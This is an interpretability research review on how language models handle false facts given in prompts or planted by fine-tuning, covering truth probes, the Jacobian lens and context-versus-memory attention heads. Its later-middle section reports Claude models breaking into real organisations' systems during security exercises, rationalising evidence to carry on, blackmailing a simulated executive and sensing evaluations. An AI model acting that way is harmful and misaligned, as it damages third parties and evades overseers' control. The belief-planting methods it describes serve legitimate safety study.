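The choice of model looks like a more promising explanation. Lampinen's main results come from Gemma 3 27B and Sturgeon's from Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemma seems easier to sway. When both answers came after the character prompt, the best probe from the stress test did worse on Gemma than on Llama, scoring 0.693 and 0.892 respectively for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, for example. Gilg and colleagues also saw larger shifts on Gemma than on a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. Neither Lampinen's nor Sturgeon's team ran its main experiment on the other's model.

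The best explanation is that the assistant in the chakras conversation had already asserted the claims in question. Length alone would not explain the result, because a long conversation of 32 biographical answers in Darwin's voice produced only a small gap. Those answers concern the character's life, not the aether. Prior assertion would also explain why the chakras conversation did not affect general facts. Sturgeon's team could test this directly with their existing challenge dialogues, which begin with the model asserting a false claim. They would need to run the truth probe on that claim after the model has defended it.

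## False facts stated in the system prompt

A developer can also give a model a false fact without giving it a character to play. Developers usually do this in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation starts. If the prompt states that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (most use 350°F), the model will probably use 450°F in its recipes. The model may treat the claim as a fact, or it may only be going along with it, as models playing historical characters mostly seem to do.

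### Three tests of belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed three tests for planted facts. The first is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven. The second is whether it stands by the fact when challenged. These two resemble the behavioural tests that Sturgeon's team gave its role-playing models. The third is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for things it knows.

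The researchers planted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers kept the most effective one. The main alternative was synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes articles, papers and textbook passages that treat the false fact as true, and the researchers train Llama on them as if they were ordinary text. They used 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 real web pages. Some of the facts concerned events after Llama's training data ends, so they did not contradict anything it had learned. The "egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

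Models usually passed the first test with either method, except on egregious facts. The methods gave different results on the second test, in which the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. One planted fact was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. In fact, about 59% voted against it. The fine-tuned model still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted model said it had been defeated.

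This evidence is weaker than it looks because the challenge allows the prompted model to ignore its system prompt, and the model can always use its stored knowledge, since prompting doesn't change its weights. In a separate debate, a second model spent several turns arguing that the Kansas story made no sense, without giving that permission. The fine-tuned model kept defending the story. The prompted model eventually apologised for its contradictions but never said that the amendment had failed.

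Slocum and colleagues also told the unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it then used the fact across a variety of their tests. But when a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the fine-tuned model did, at least for the more plausible falsehoods. Low-stakes tests therefore can't show whether a model believes a supplied fact or is only pretending to.

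The same claim, in the same words, affected answers least when it was in the system prompt and most when it seemed to come from a web search. A model that simply obeyed instructions would probably show the opposite pattern, so a model that adopts a claim it has supposedly looked up may be weighing evidence. The results for system prompts may also understate how much context can change what a model accepts.

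### Two kinds of probe

For the third test, the researchers trained a truth probe at layer 35 of each edited model, using 200 general-knowledge statements. They then applied the probe to a question followed by the planted answer, and to the same question followed by the real one. The edit counted as successful if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the real one as false, for instance by scoring 0.9 for cakes baked at 450°F and 0.2 for 350°F. Both prompting and fine-tuning usually achieved this, again except on egregious facts.

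By this measure, a falsehood stated in the system prompt moves towards the known truths. But this probe, like the one that reversed on opposite day, may only be tracking which answer fits the conversation, and here that is the false answer.

The researchers therefore built a stricter, "adversarial" probe. They used 60 facts, each on its own topic, and planted 20 false ones and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, leaving the other 20 unplanted. They trained the probe on 59 topics, labelling planted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the remaining one. The probe could tell most planted falsehoods from true statements, including falsehoods planted by prompting. It failed only on the most plausible falsehoods planted by fine-tuning, namely all of those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

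As with retraining on opposite-day prompts, the new labels steer the probe away from whatever planted falsehoods share with known truths and toward a feature that still separates the two. That feature could mark disbelief or something else, such as a trace of the synthetic documents. The team therefore also planted true facts, which a probe that detected only the planting would misclassify. When they left these planted truths out of the training, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about past events, so the documents leave some trace.

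The team also examined which interpretable features one stricter probe relied on. Some activated on false statements and conspiracy theories, and others on "what if" scenarios, so the model may represent planted facts partly as hypotheticals. Another group responded to whether something is normal or surprising. That probably reflects the style of the synthetic documents, which use more words for surprise than web pages do, rather than disbelief.

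### One model for any fact in a tag

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents takes a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tried to train a single model that would believe whatever a developer put inside a "facts" tag in its system prompt.

Each training example starts with a false fact in the tag and continues with a document that assumes the fact is true. Only the document counts towards the loss, so the model learns to predict what people would write if the tagged fact were true. The researchers added some true facts so that the tag would not simply mark falsehoods. They also added ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag so that the model would otherwise behave as before. They then tested the model on facts that were not in its training data.

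An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. (For answers that never mention the tag, an appendix gives about 0.54 after 100 facts, so the headline figures may include some that do.)

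The starting figure of 0.09 makes the original model seem to reject the fact more often than it does. In a related test, the original model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of answers, but it did so without naming the source in only 8%. Someone who says "according to the briefing" may still believe the briefing, so the measure mixes belief with attribution. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, training raised the share of answers that acted on the fact to about 90%. The share that also left out the source stayed at or below 20%, so most of the answers that seemed to show belief relied openly on the tag.

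False claims about events after the end of the training data were among the most difficult to make the model treat as its own knowledge when they were stated in a tag. In the earlier study, which used ordinary document fine-tuning, they were the falsehoods that were hardest to detect with a probe. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model has no memory of the event, so it attributes the claim to the only place it could have come from.

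Belief in the tagged claims was weaker when users challenged them. In one test, the user asks whether the tagged claim is accurate, then twice tells the model that reliable sources contradict it. The original model maintained the false claim through both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, and the tag-trained model did so in 47%. Models fine-tuned on a single fact withstood such challenges better than the tag-trained model.

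Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the model acted on the fact without naming its source and 0 otherwise. This raised the share that still held to the fact after both rebuttals to 55%, and the model matched single-fact fine-tuning on some tests. But the reward is nearly the same as the definition of belief used to grade the model. They warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag, and that training against one of their own metrics makes the tests harder to trust.

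### The Jacobian lens

A measure taken inside the model that is not used as a reward would help here. Sutradhar and Roger chose the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Like the logit lens, it turns an activation from a middle layer into a ranked list of words, but it also estimates the average effect of the remaining layers, which the logit lens skips.

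Imagine changing the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount. The final-layer vectors at that position and at every later position $t'$ then change too, and for a small enough nudge the change is proportional to the nudge. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the proportions. On one prompt it depends on how that prompt happens to use the information, so Gurnee's team averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

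$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output steps, with norm standing for the final rescaling:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Suppose a model has only two output words, and its final vector has two entries, the first of which favours "true" and the second "false". On average, raising the first entry of a middle-layer activation by 0.01 raises the second entry of the final vector by 0.02. Raising the second middle-layer entry by 0.01 raises the first final entry by 0.005. Then

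$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit lens reads the activation (1, 0.2) directly and ranks "true" first. Without the rescaling, the Jacobian lens gives "true" a score of 0.1 and "false" a score of 2, because the later layers would usually turn this activation into a higher score for "false".

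The result is a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say now or later. The method handles only concepts that fit in a single token and works best in the middle layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these span roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth, according to Barez and colleagues.

Sutradhar and Roger listed the lens's top ten words at each position and layer, and counted how many meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" in English or Chinese. A score of 0.5 means one such word in every two lists on average. The table gives averages over layers 16 to 28 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, just after the model has read the tag.

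| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |
| Tag-trained | False | 0.013 |

The original model therefore represents the supplied fact as false as soon as it has read it, while the tag-trained model does not. The same difference held over the text of an answer. The original model seldom answers as though the fact were its own knowledge, so the researchers gave it answers that the tag-trained model had written, and it still represented the fact as false while processing text that relied on it.

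But a low score may not mean that the model accepts the fact. The researchers also put Marks and Tegmark's false statements in the system prompt without any tag. The original model scored 1.74 and the trained models only 0.31 to 0.34, so training made them generally less likely to register falsehoods in a system prompt. The lens also captures only what a model is disposed to say. Gurnee's team found that most of a model's features lie outside the part of its activations that the lens describes, and Sutradhar and Roger's pipeline removed hedging and any hint of the real fact from the training documents. A model trained on those documents could lose the tendency to say "false" but still represent the falsity elsewhere, and one of Slocum's stricter probes could be used to look for it there.

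The score also didn't predict which facts the tag-trained model would hold on to when challenged (the rank correlation was 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the model held on to facts with higher falsity scores less often, with a moderate correlation of −0.37.

### Real or fictional

Training on confident documents about things that don't exist might also damage a model's sense of what is real. To check, Sutradhar and Roger asked models about named things, using prompts such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

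$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}.$$

If "real" has a probability of 0.06 and "fictional" 0.54, then $p(e)$ is 0.1. Subtracting the average $p(e)$ for fictional things from the average for the matching real ones gives 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. One set of 24 pairs matched famous fictional things with real ones, such as Hogwarts with Eton College, and the other matched invented names with real ones, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy.

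| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented names | Average $p(e)$ for invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Tag-trained | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

Learning one false fact from synthetic documents made a model much more likely to call invented things real. The effect was smaller in the tag-trained model, although it was trained on documents about many more false facts. Presumably it had learned to use the false facts only when a prompt had a tag, and the test prompts had none. Neither method made the models less likely to call real things real.

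### A false premise about the model's own situation

A premise can also be about the model's own situation. Sutradhar and Roger put a model in a simulated company where it could blackmail an executive, and told it the scenario was a real deployment. The blackmail rate did not clearly change. The model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs with no such statement, 8 with the statement in the tag, 13 with it in the system prompt and 20 with it in the user's message. They do not claim the model believed the statement, because behaviour alone can't distinguish belief from going along with it.

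For a series of security exercises in 2026, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them connected, and in a few runs they broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic published the first explanation on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It described the models as acting on a false belief, since they had been told there was no internet and took the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The main evidence was that the models treated their surroundings as part of the exercise in much of their written reasoning.

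Anthropic revised this in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concedes that Anthropic should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It now describes two faults, biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness in pursuing the task.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result the model had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

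Part of this gap is legitimate, because the copies had not been told that everything was a simulation. Suppose a model that trusts its instructions starts with odds of 999 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and a real system is four times as likely as a simulation to produce each result it sees. After five independent results the odds are about even, and after ten they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a real system. A well-made simulation would also produce realistic results, which makes each one weaker evidence, but Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, so trust in the instructions is a better excuse for its early conclusions than for its later ones.

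Anthropic then reran parts of the transcript, inserting signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to a harmful plan. These signs raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without them. If the model had followed the plan because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the harmful actions. However, the model may still have thought a simulation more likely, which is compatible with saying that the target "may be real". When the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model dropped the original plan in every rerun, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

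The model's tendency to continue what it is already doing also seems to matter. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when placed last in the context, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier.

The other models responded to different premises. An internal research model broke off its attack in 5.5% of reruns from the point where it had recognised a real company. It did so in every rerun if the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in none if they started it with a statement that the situation was a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 usually acknowledged that its target was a real company but wrongly thought that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real reduced the share of reruns in which it engaged with the target only from 69% to 67%, while a notice that access was not permitted reduced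 it to 23%.

These results describe text and actions, so they don't show whether Mythos 5 internally represented the environment as possibly real while calling it a simulation. That would require measuring its activations, and Anthropic's evidence from them is weak. Anthropic used a tool that generates written descriptions of activations. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, a description suggested that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive on its own. A second tool found internal signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

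Neither tool was the Jacobian lens, which could be more informative. In safety tests, Gurnee's team found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens's readings even though the model had not said that it was being tested, and removing those representations sometimes led the model to behave harmfully. If Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, "fake" should have stayed prominent in the readings throughout the run, but if it was rationalising, signs of "real" should have appeared as the evidence accumulated, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

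This kind of behaviour may not require a false premise about internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of separate tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

Anthropic now scores internal readings for signs that a model treats its situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts reached the threshold, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

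## Attention heads that favour the stated fact or the remembered one

When a false statement in the prompt changes a model's answer, some part of the network must carry the false word to the position where the model produces its next token. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 each found a few attention heads that strongly influenced whether the model gave the supplied answer or the remembered one.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", which are much shorter than the planted documents and long conversations in other experiments. The premise favours London, while the model's stored knowledge favours Warsaw. The prompt doesn't specify whether to accept the premise or correct it, so neither answer is clearly a mistake.

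### Two routes to the last token

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, switched off parts of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, on similar prompts and measured how much the probability of the original answer changed. Switching off MLPs had a strong effect in the early layers and almost none in the late ones, while switching off attention at the last token mattered in the middle and late layers. This suggests that early MLPs add stored information about France to the residual stream at the word "France", and that later attention heads retrieve "Paris" from there. A copying head only has to attend to the false capital in the premise and copy it to the last token.

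Next, they stopped the last token from attending to particular words. It needed to attend to the question's relation ("the capital of") in the early to middle layers and to the country a little later, before it collected an answer. When the model was going to answer from memory, blocking attention to the false capital raised the probability of the true one, but blocking attention to the country's name in the premise lowered it. So the false premise also helps the model recall the true capital, because it names the country.

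A true answer can also come from copying. When one sentence of the prompt gave the true capital and another gave a false one, GPT-2 XL answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time. It mostly copied the word from the true sentence instead of recalling it from the country's name.

### How the contributions add up

Head attribution measures how much a single attention head adds to the logit of each possible next token. If head $j$ adds the vector $o_j$ to the residual stream at the last position, its contribution to the difference between the two answers is

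$$D_j = (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})^\top o_j,$$

where $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ for the word $w$. A positive $D_j$ favours the supplied answer and a negative one favours the remembered answer. The contributions of all the components sum to the model's final logit difference, apart from the rescaling step before the output.

Here is an example with invented logits.

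| Component | Adds to "Warsaw" | Adds to "London" | $D_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall head | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Copying head | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Suppressing head | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Everything else | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "London" is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or about 0.38. Removing the suppressing head changes the total to +1 and the probability of "London" to 0.73. Multiplying that head's output by 5 instead makes its contribution −7.5 and the total −6.5, so the model is almost certain to answer "Warsaw". The logit of "Warsaw" is 7 in all three cases, so a model can switch to the true answer without recalling it any more strongly.

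The sum includes only what a head adds directly to the output and leaves out its effect on later heads.

### Scaling a single head

Yu's team applied head attribution to Pythia-1.4B, an open research model from EleutherAI with 384 attention heads (16 in each of 24 layers). They used 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the premise. They multiplied the output of the most promising heads by a factor $\alpha$ and kept the two with the strongest effects. The memory head was 15.7 (layer 15, head 7), and the context head was 19.14, though it also appears in the paper as 19.12 and 19.4.

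Scaling the memory head by a factor of −0.7 made the model switch to the supplied city in 86% of the prompts that it had answered from memory. On the full set of 62,992 prompts, which pair each country with every other country's capital, supplied answers rose from 26% to 86% and remembered ones fell from 43% to 4%. Before the scaling, many of the other answers repeated the country's name.

Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 reverses it, so a head that favoured Warsaw over London now favours London over Warsaw. In the invented example, the recall head's contribution would go from −4 to +2.8, whereas deleting the head would only bring it to 0.

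Pushing the model towards its memory was harder. Turning the memory head up raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%, and turning the context head down did no better. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention may not be enough for this, because the MLPs store the facts.

The intervention also changed the form of the replies. Before it, about 13% began by restating the premise's wording, "The capital of Poland is". Afterwards, about 91% did, and 92% of those went on to give the supplied city. A model that is repeating a sentence word for word will probably finish it the same way, so part of the head's effect may come from this change of format rather than from a direct choice between the two cities.

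The memory head also seems to specialise in geography. The researchers broke its weights down into the directions it writes to most strongly and translated these into words. One direction gave "Italian", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples". The same factors did not carry over to CounterFact, a dataset of false claims on many subjects, such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google". There, the interventions lowered the shares of both supplied and remembered answers and raised the share that were neither. If the head represented whether a claim is true, it should have transferred better.

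### Facts that are common in the training data

Before looking at individual heads, Yu's team studied which prompts a model answers from memory. They counted how often each country and capital appears in the Pile, the collection of 210 million documents that EleutherAI used to train Pythia. The more often a country appeared, the more likely the model was to answer with the capital it remembered. Models also often gave the remembered capital when the prompt supplied a common city like Beijing, but gave the supplied city when it was a rare one like Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This may be because the model strongly associates Beijing with China, and so is less likely to name it as the capital of another country.

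Larger models gave more remembered answers, up to the largest size tested (2.8 billion parameters). The increase came first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones. Reversing the memory head removed the effect of frequency, while turning up the context head did not.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated these tests on 31 models. Remembered answers clearly increased with the country's frequency in 17 of them, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Those two were trained on about 120 times as much text as Pythia, so they may have learned even the rare capitals well. However, the team had no access to Qwen's training data and estimated frequency from a general collection of text, so the estimates may be wrong.

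Larger models again tended to answer from memory more often, but small models sometimes followed a false premise only because they had not learned the correct answer. Without any premise, Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the authors in a set of 500 books. Capitals are a fairer test because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters can name most of them.

### Heads that push the false word down

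Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a wider range of facts from CounterFact and a different form of prompt, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They ran 10,000 of these prompts on each of two models, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the much larger Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 favoured the false word in 96% of cases, and Pythia favoured the true one in about 30%.

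The logit lens, applied at each layer and position, showed that in GPT-2's early layers the true answer was most visible at the subject ("iPhone") and the false one at the word "Google". In the later layers, both were strongest at the last token. The logits of both words grew from below 1 to around 15 across the network. The false word had the higher logit only after about the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to its lead than the MLPs did.

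L9H6 (head 6 of layer 9), L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly favoured the false word, while L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true one. The last two accounted for about 70% of all the contributions in the network that favoured the true answer.

L10H7 and L11H10, which favour "Apple", attended mainly to "Google" rather than "iPhone". They lowered the logit of "Google" more than any other head did and did not raise the logit of "Apple", so they resemble the suppressing head in the invented example. When Ortu's team disabled both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.1% to 0.7%.

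McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already explained what L10H7 does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" because the word has just appeared. L10H7 detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. They estimate that this accounts for 77% of the head's effect across text like GPT-2's training data. The mechanism depends only on the model being about to repeat "love", not on any information about whether "love" is true or false.

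An experiment without any false statements supports this reading. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, while L10H7 and L11H10 suppress it. The first three are among the heads that promote "Google" in Ortu's prompts, and the other two are both of the heads that suppress it, so these heads have the same effects on a name that is neither true nor false.

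Ortu's team also tested whether the suppressing heads could change the answer. In each head, they multiplied a single attention weight by 5, the one from the last token to the false word:

$$A_{t,t'} \leftarrow 5\, A_{t,t'}.$$

Changing two attention weights in GPT-2 raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%, and changing three in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%. A head's attention weights normally sum to 1, but this change pushes any weight above 0.2 past 1, which the head could never do by itself.

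The gain is also weaker evidence of recall than it seems, because the subject often contains the answer. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms*," report that more than half of the GPT-2 prompts concern cars or electronics, and that in most of these the product's name includes the company's, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". Once the heads suppress a false "Google", the model can copy "Nintendo" from the subject. In a similar reproduction, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, multiplied the weights by 10, and GPT-2 then gave the true answer to 71% of prompts whose subject contained it and 23% of the others.

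Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 completed only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts correctly without the false premise, although the original paper states that the models completed all of them correctly. After filtering out the rest, they still reproduced the main results for both models. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the influence was less concentrated in a few heads. Increasing the weights of the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised its share only from 15% to 22%.

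### Finding heads by path patching

Deleting a head and measuring the change in the output can give the wrong idea of its importance, because the deletion also changes what other heads do. In the invented example, deleting the copying head should lower the score for "London" by 6. But the suppressing head then has nothing to suppress, which restores 1.5, so the score falls by only 4.5. Wang and colleagues also found backup heads that start copying names only when the usual ones are missing.

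Path patching is a stricter form of activation patching, introduced to stop other heads from compensating when one head is changed. It replaces one head's output with that head's output from a run on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the crucial information, and keeps the original outputs of all the other heads. Any change in the answer therefore comes directly from the replaced head.

Jin's team used this to rank the heads of eight models. For the supplied answer, the corrupted prompt had a marker for an unknown word in place of the false capital. The score of head $j$ is

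$$S_j = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(P_x(c) - P_x(m)\big) - \big(P_{x,j}(c) - P_{x,j}(m)\big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the supplied answer, $m$ the remembered one, $P_x$ the model's probability on prompt $x$, and $P_{x,j}$ its probability with head $j$ replaced. In the invented example, $P_x(c) - P_x(m)$ is 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24. Suppose that the corrupted prompt leaves the copying and suppressing heads with nothing to contribute. Replacing the copying head brings the difference close to −1, which gives a score of about +0.75. Replacing the suppressing head brings it to +0.46, for a score of about −0.71. To make a model follow the premise, one would then remove the heads with the lowest scores, such as the suppressing head.

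Before using path patching, Jin and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by how sensitive the output was to small changes in each head. They examined the top 5% for each kind of answer, remembered or supplied. In GPT-2 XL, the highest-ranked heads for each kind mostly brought that answer to the last token. The important heads were in the middle and late layers.

For the main experiment, the researchers removed the heads that most opposed the desired answer by zeroing their outputs. They chose how many to remove on a separate set of prompts, and removing 5%, or about 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, usually worked well. The prompts covered only capitals that the model knew. Averaged over the eight models, removing the heads that opposed remembered answers raised the share of those answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing the heads that opposed supplied answers raised their share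 from 50.3% to 88.8%. The table also includes an instruction to answer from "internal memory" and ignore the context.

| Model | Remembered answers, unmodified | With the instruction | With heads removed | Supplied answers, unmodified | With heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 12.5% | 97.9% | 40.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 29.8% | 93.3% | 62.5% | 99.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3% | 36.0% | 98.1% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
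| LLaMA2-13B | 60.6% | 0.4% | 86.3% | 39.4% | 92.1% |

The instruction backfired in all four models, while removing heads worked in both directions. Removing heads could therefore make a model answer reliably from memory, which Yu's team could not do with one head.

Heads selected using questions about capitals also affected answers about official languages, countries and continents. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of answers about official languages that came from memory rose from 19% to 74%. Jin's team conclude that they had found universal memory and context heads. But all of these questions concern places, so the result is compatible with Yu's finding that the memory head specialises in geography. In the one test Jin's team ran on general questions, they gave the models five retrieved passages. Removing 3% of the heads raised GPT-2 XL's recall of the correct answers from 45.6% to 52.2%, a much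 smaller gain.

Setting a head's output to zero is also an imprecise way to remove the head. Wang's team found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output, so they replaced each head's output with an average instead. Jin's team acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they did not check how removing them affects the model's other abilities.

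### Copying a claim without accepting it

The three studies provide good evidence that particular heads cause a model to give the stated or the remembered answer in short prompts of a fixed form. A head's effect may still depend on the prompt, since later research that Fouilhé's team discuss found that heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two facts changes slightly. A single direction in one layer of a fine-tuned model can also control whether the model answers from the context or from memory, according to research that *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes.

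A head can copy a word from a sentence that denies the claim, so copying does not show that the model takes the premise to be true. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced "The capital of Poland is London" with "The capital of Poland is not London" and asked the same question. The table shows the share of 2,000 prompts in which Pythia gave the supplied city a higher probability than the true capital.

| Model | After "is London" | After "is not London" |
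|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 96% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | 84% | 68% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 47% | 27% |
| Pythia-12B | 51% | 9% |

The smallest model gives the same answers whether the sentence asserts or denies the claim, so its answers aren't evidence that it has accepted anything. The largest model does respond to "not", although nobody has shown which heads are responsible. In about a quarter of cases, Pythia-1.4B, where Yu's team found their two heads, still preferred the city that the prompt had just ruled out.

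Other changes unrelated to evidence also had large effects. Ending the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of the question raised the share of remembered answers in Qwen3-14B from 0% to 95%. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the premise and the question raised the share of supplied answers from 29% to 93%, though the same paragraph lowered it in many newer models.

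The experiments also don't directly test supposition. Yu's and Jin's prompts assert the false claim, and Ortu's all begin with "Redefine:", which reads more like an instruction to change a definition than a report of fact. When Dotsinski's team varied that word in prompts to GPT-2, the share of true answers was 5.0% with "Redefine", 3.4% with "Fact Check", 6.3% with "Validate" and 1.9% with "Review". Asking a question instead of repeating the sentence had a much larger effect, raising the share to about 50%. Campregher and colleagues came closer to a direct test by using "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true", and GPT-2's main heads favoured the same answer after both. However, GPT-2 small is a weak model from 2019, so a current model may well treat the two differently.

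None of the three teams applied a truth probe, so a model could have copied "London" while representing the premise as false, as the original Qwen3-8B seemed to do with tagged facts. To check this, one could replace the outputs of the context heads and apply a truth probe to "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" at a later position. If the answer changed but the probe's score did not, the heads would be selecting a word without changing what the model represents as true.

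## Whether those heads keep their roles when the prompt changes

Most of the evidence for context heads and memory heads comes from short prompts that state a false fact and then repeat the sentence or ask about it. Campregher and colleagues reran Ortu's experiments to see how far the results depend on that format. They reproduced the main finding in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. Strengthening a few heads' attention to the false word made true answers more common. When they did the same to random heads in GPT-2, the model still mostly repeated the falsehood.

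They then changed the grammar of GPT-2's prompts. With the original pattern in both sentences, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts before the intervention and 5,274 after it. When the first sentence read "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and the second kept the old pattern, it gave 2,186 true answers before the intervention and 7,651 after it. The heads still had an effect, but the mismatch in grammar alone had already increased the number of true answers about fivefold. This means that much of the time when GPT-2 seems to follow the premise, it is continuing a repeated pattern.

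### False words or any repeated word

The heads that push down "Google" could be responding to a conflict with stored knowledge or to any word that the model is about to copy. Campregher's team tested this by putting the true word in the premise, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads targeted only falsehoods, strengthening their attention to that word should have had no effect, but the share of true answers fell steadily as the attention increased. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time at 5 times the normal weight and less than 70% at 10 times. Pythia also fell below 70% at 10 times, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also". These results support McDougall's account, in which such heads suppress copying in general.

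Some heads in Pythia-6.9B also switch between promoting the true word and promoting the false one, depending on the subject matter. Head L24H5 promotes the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search that pools all the prompts would miss it. In GPT-2, the important heads varied in strength between subjects but did not switch.

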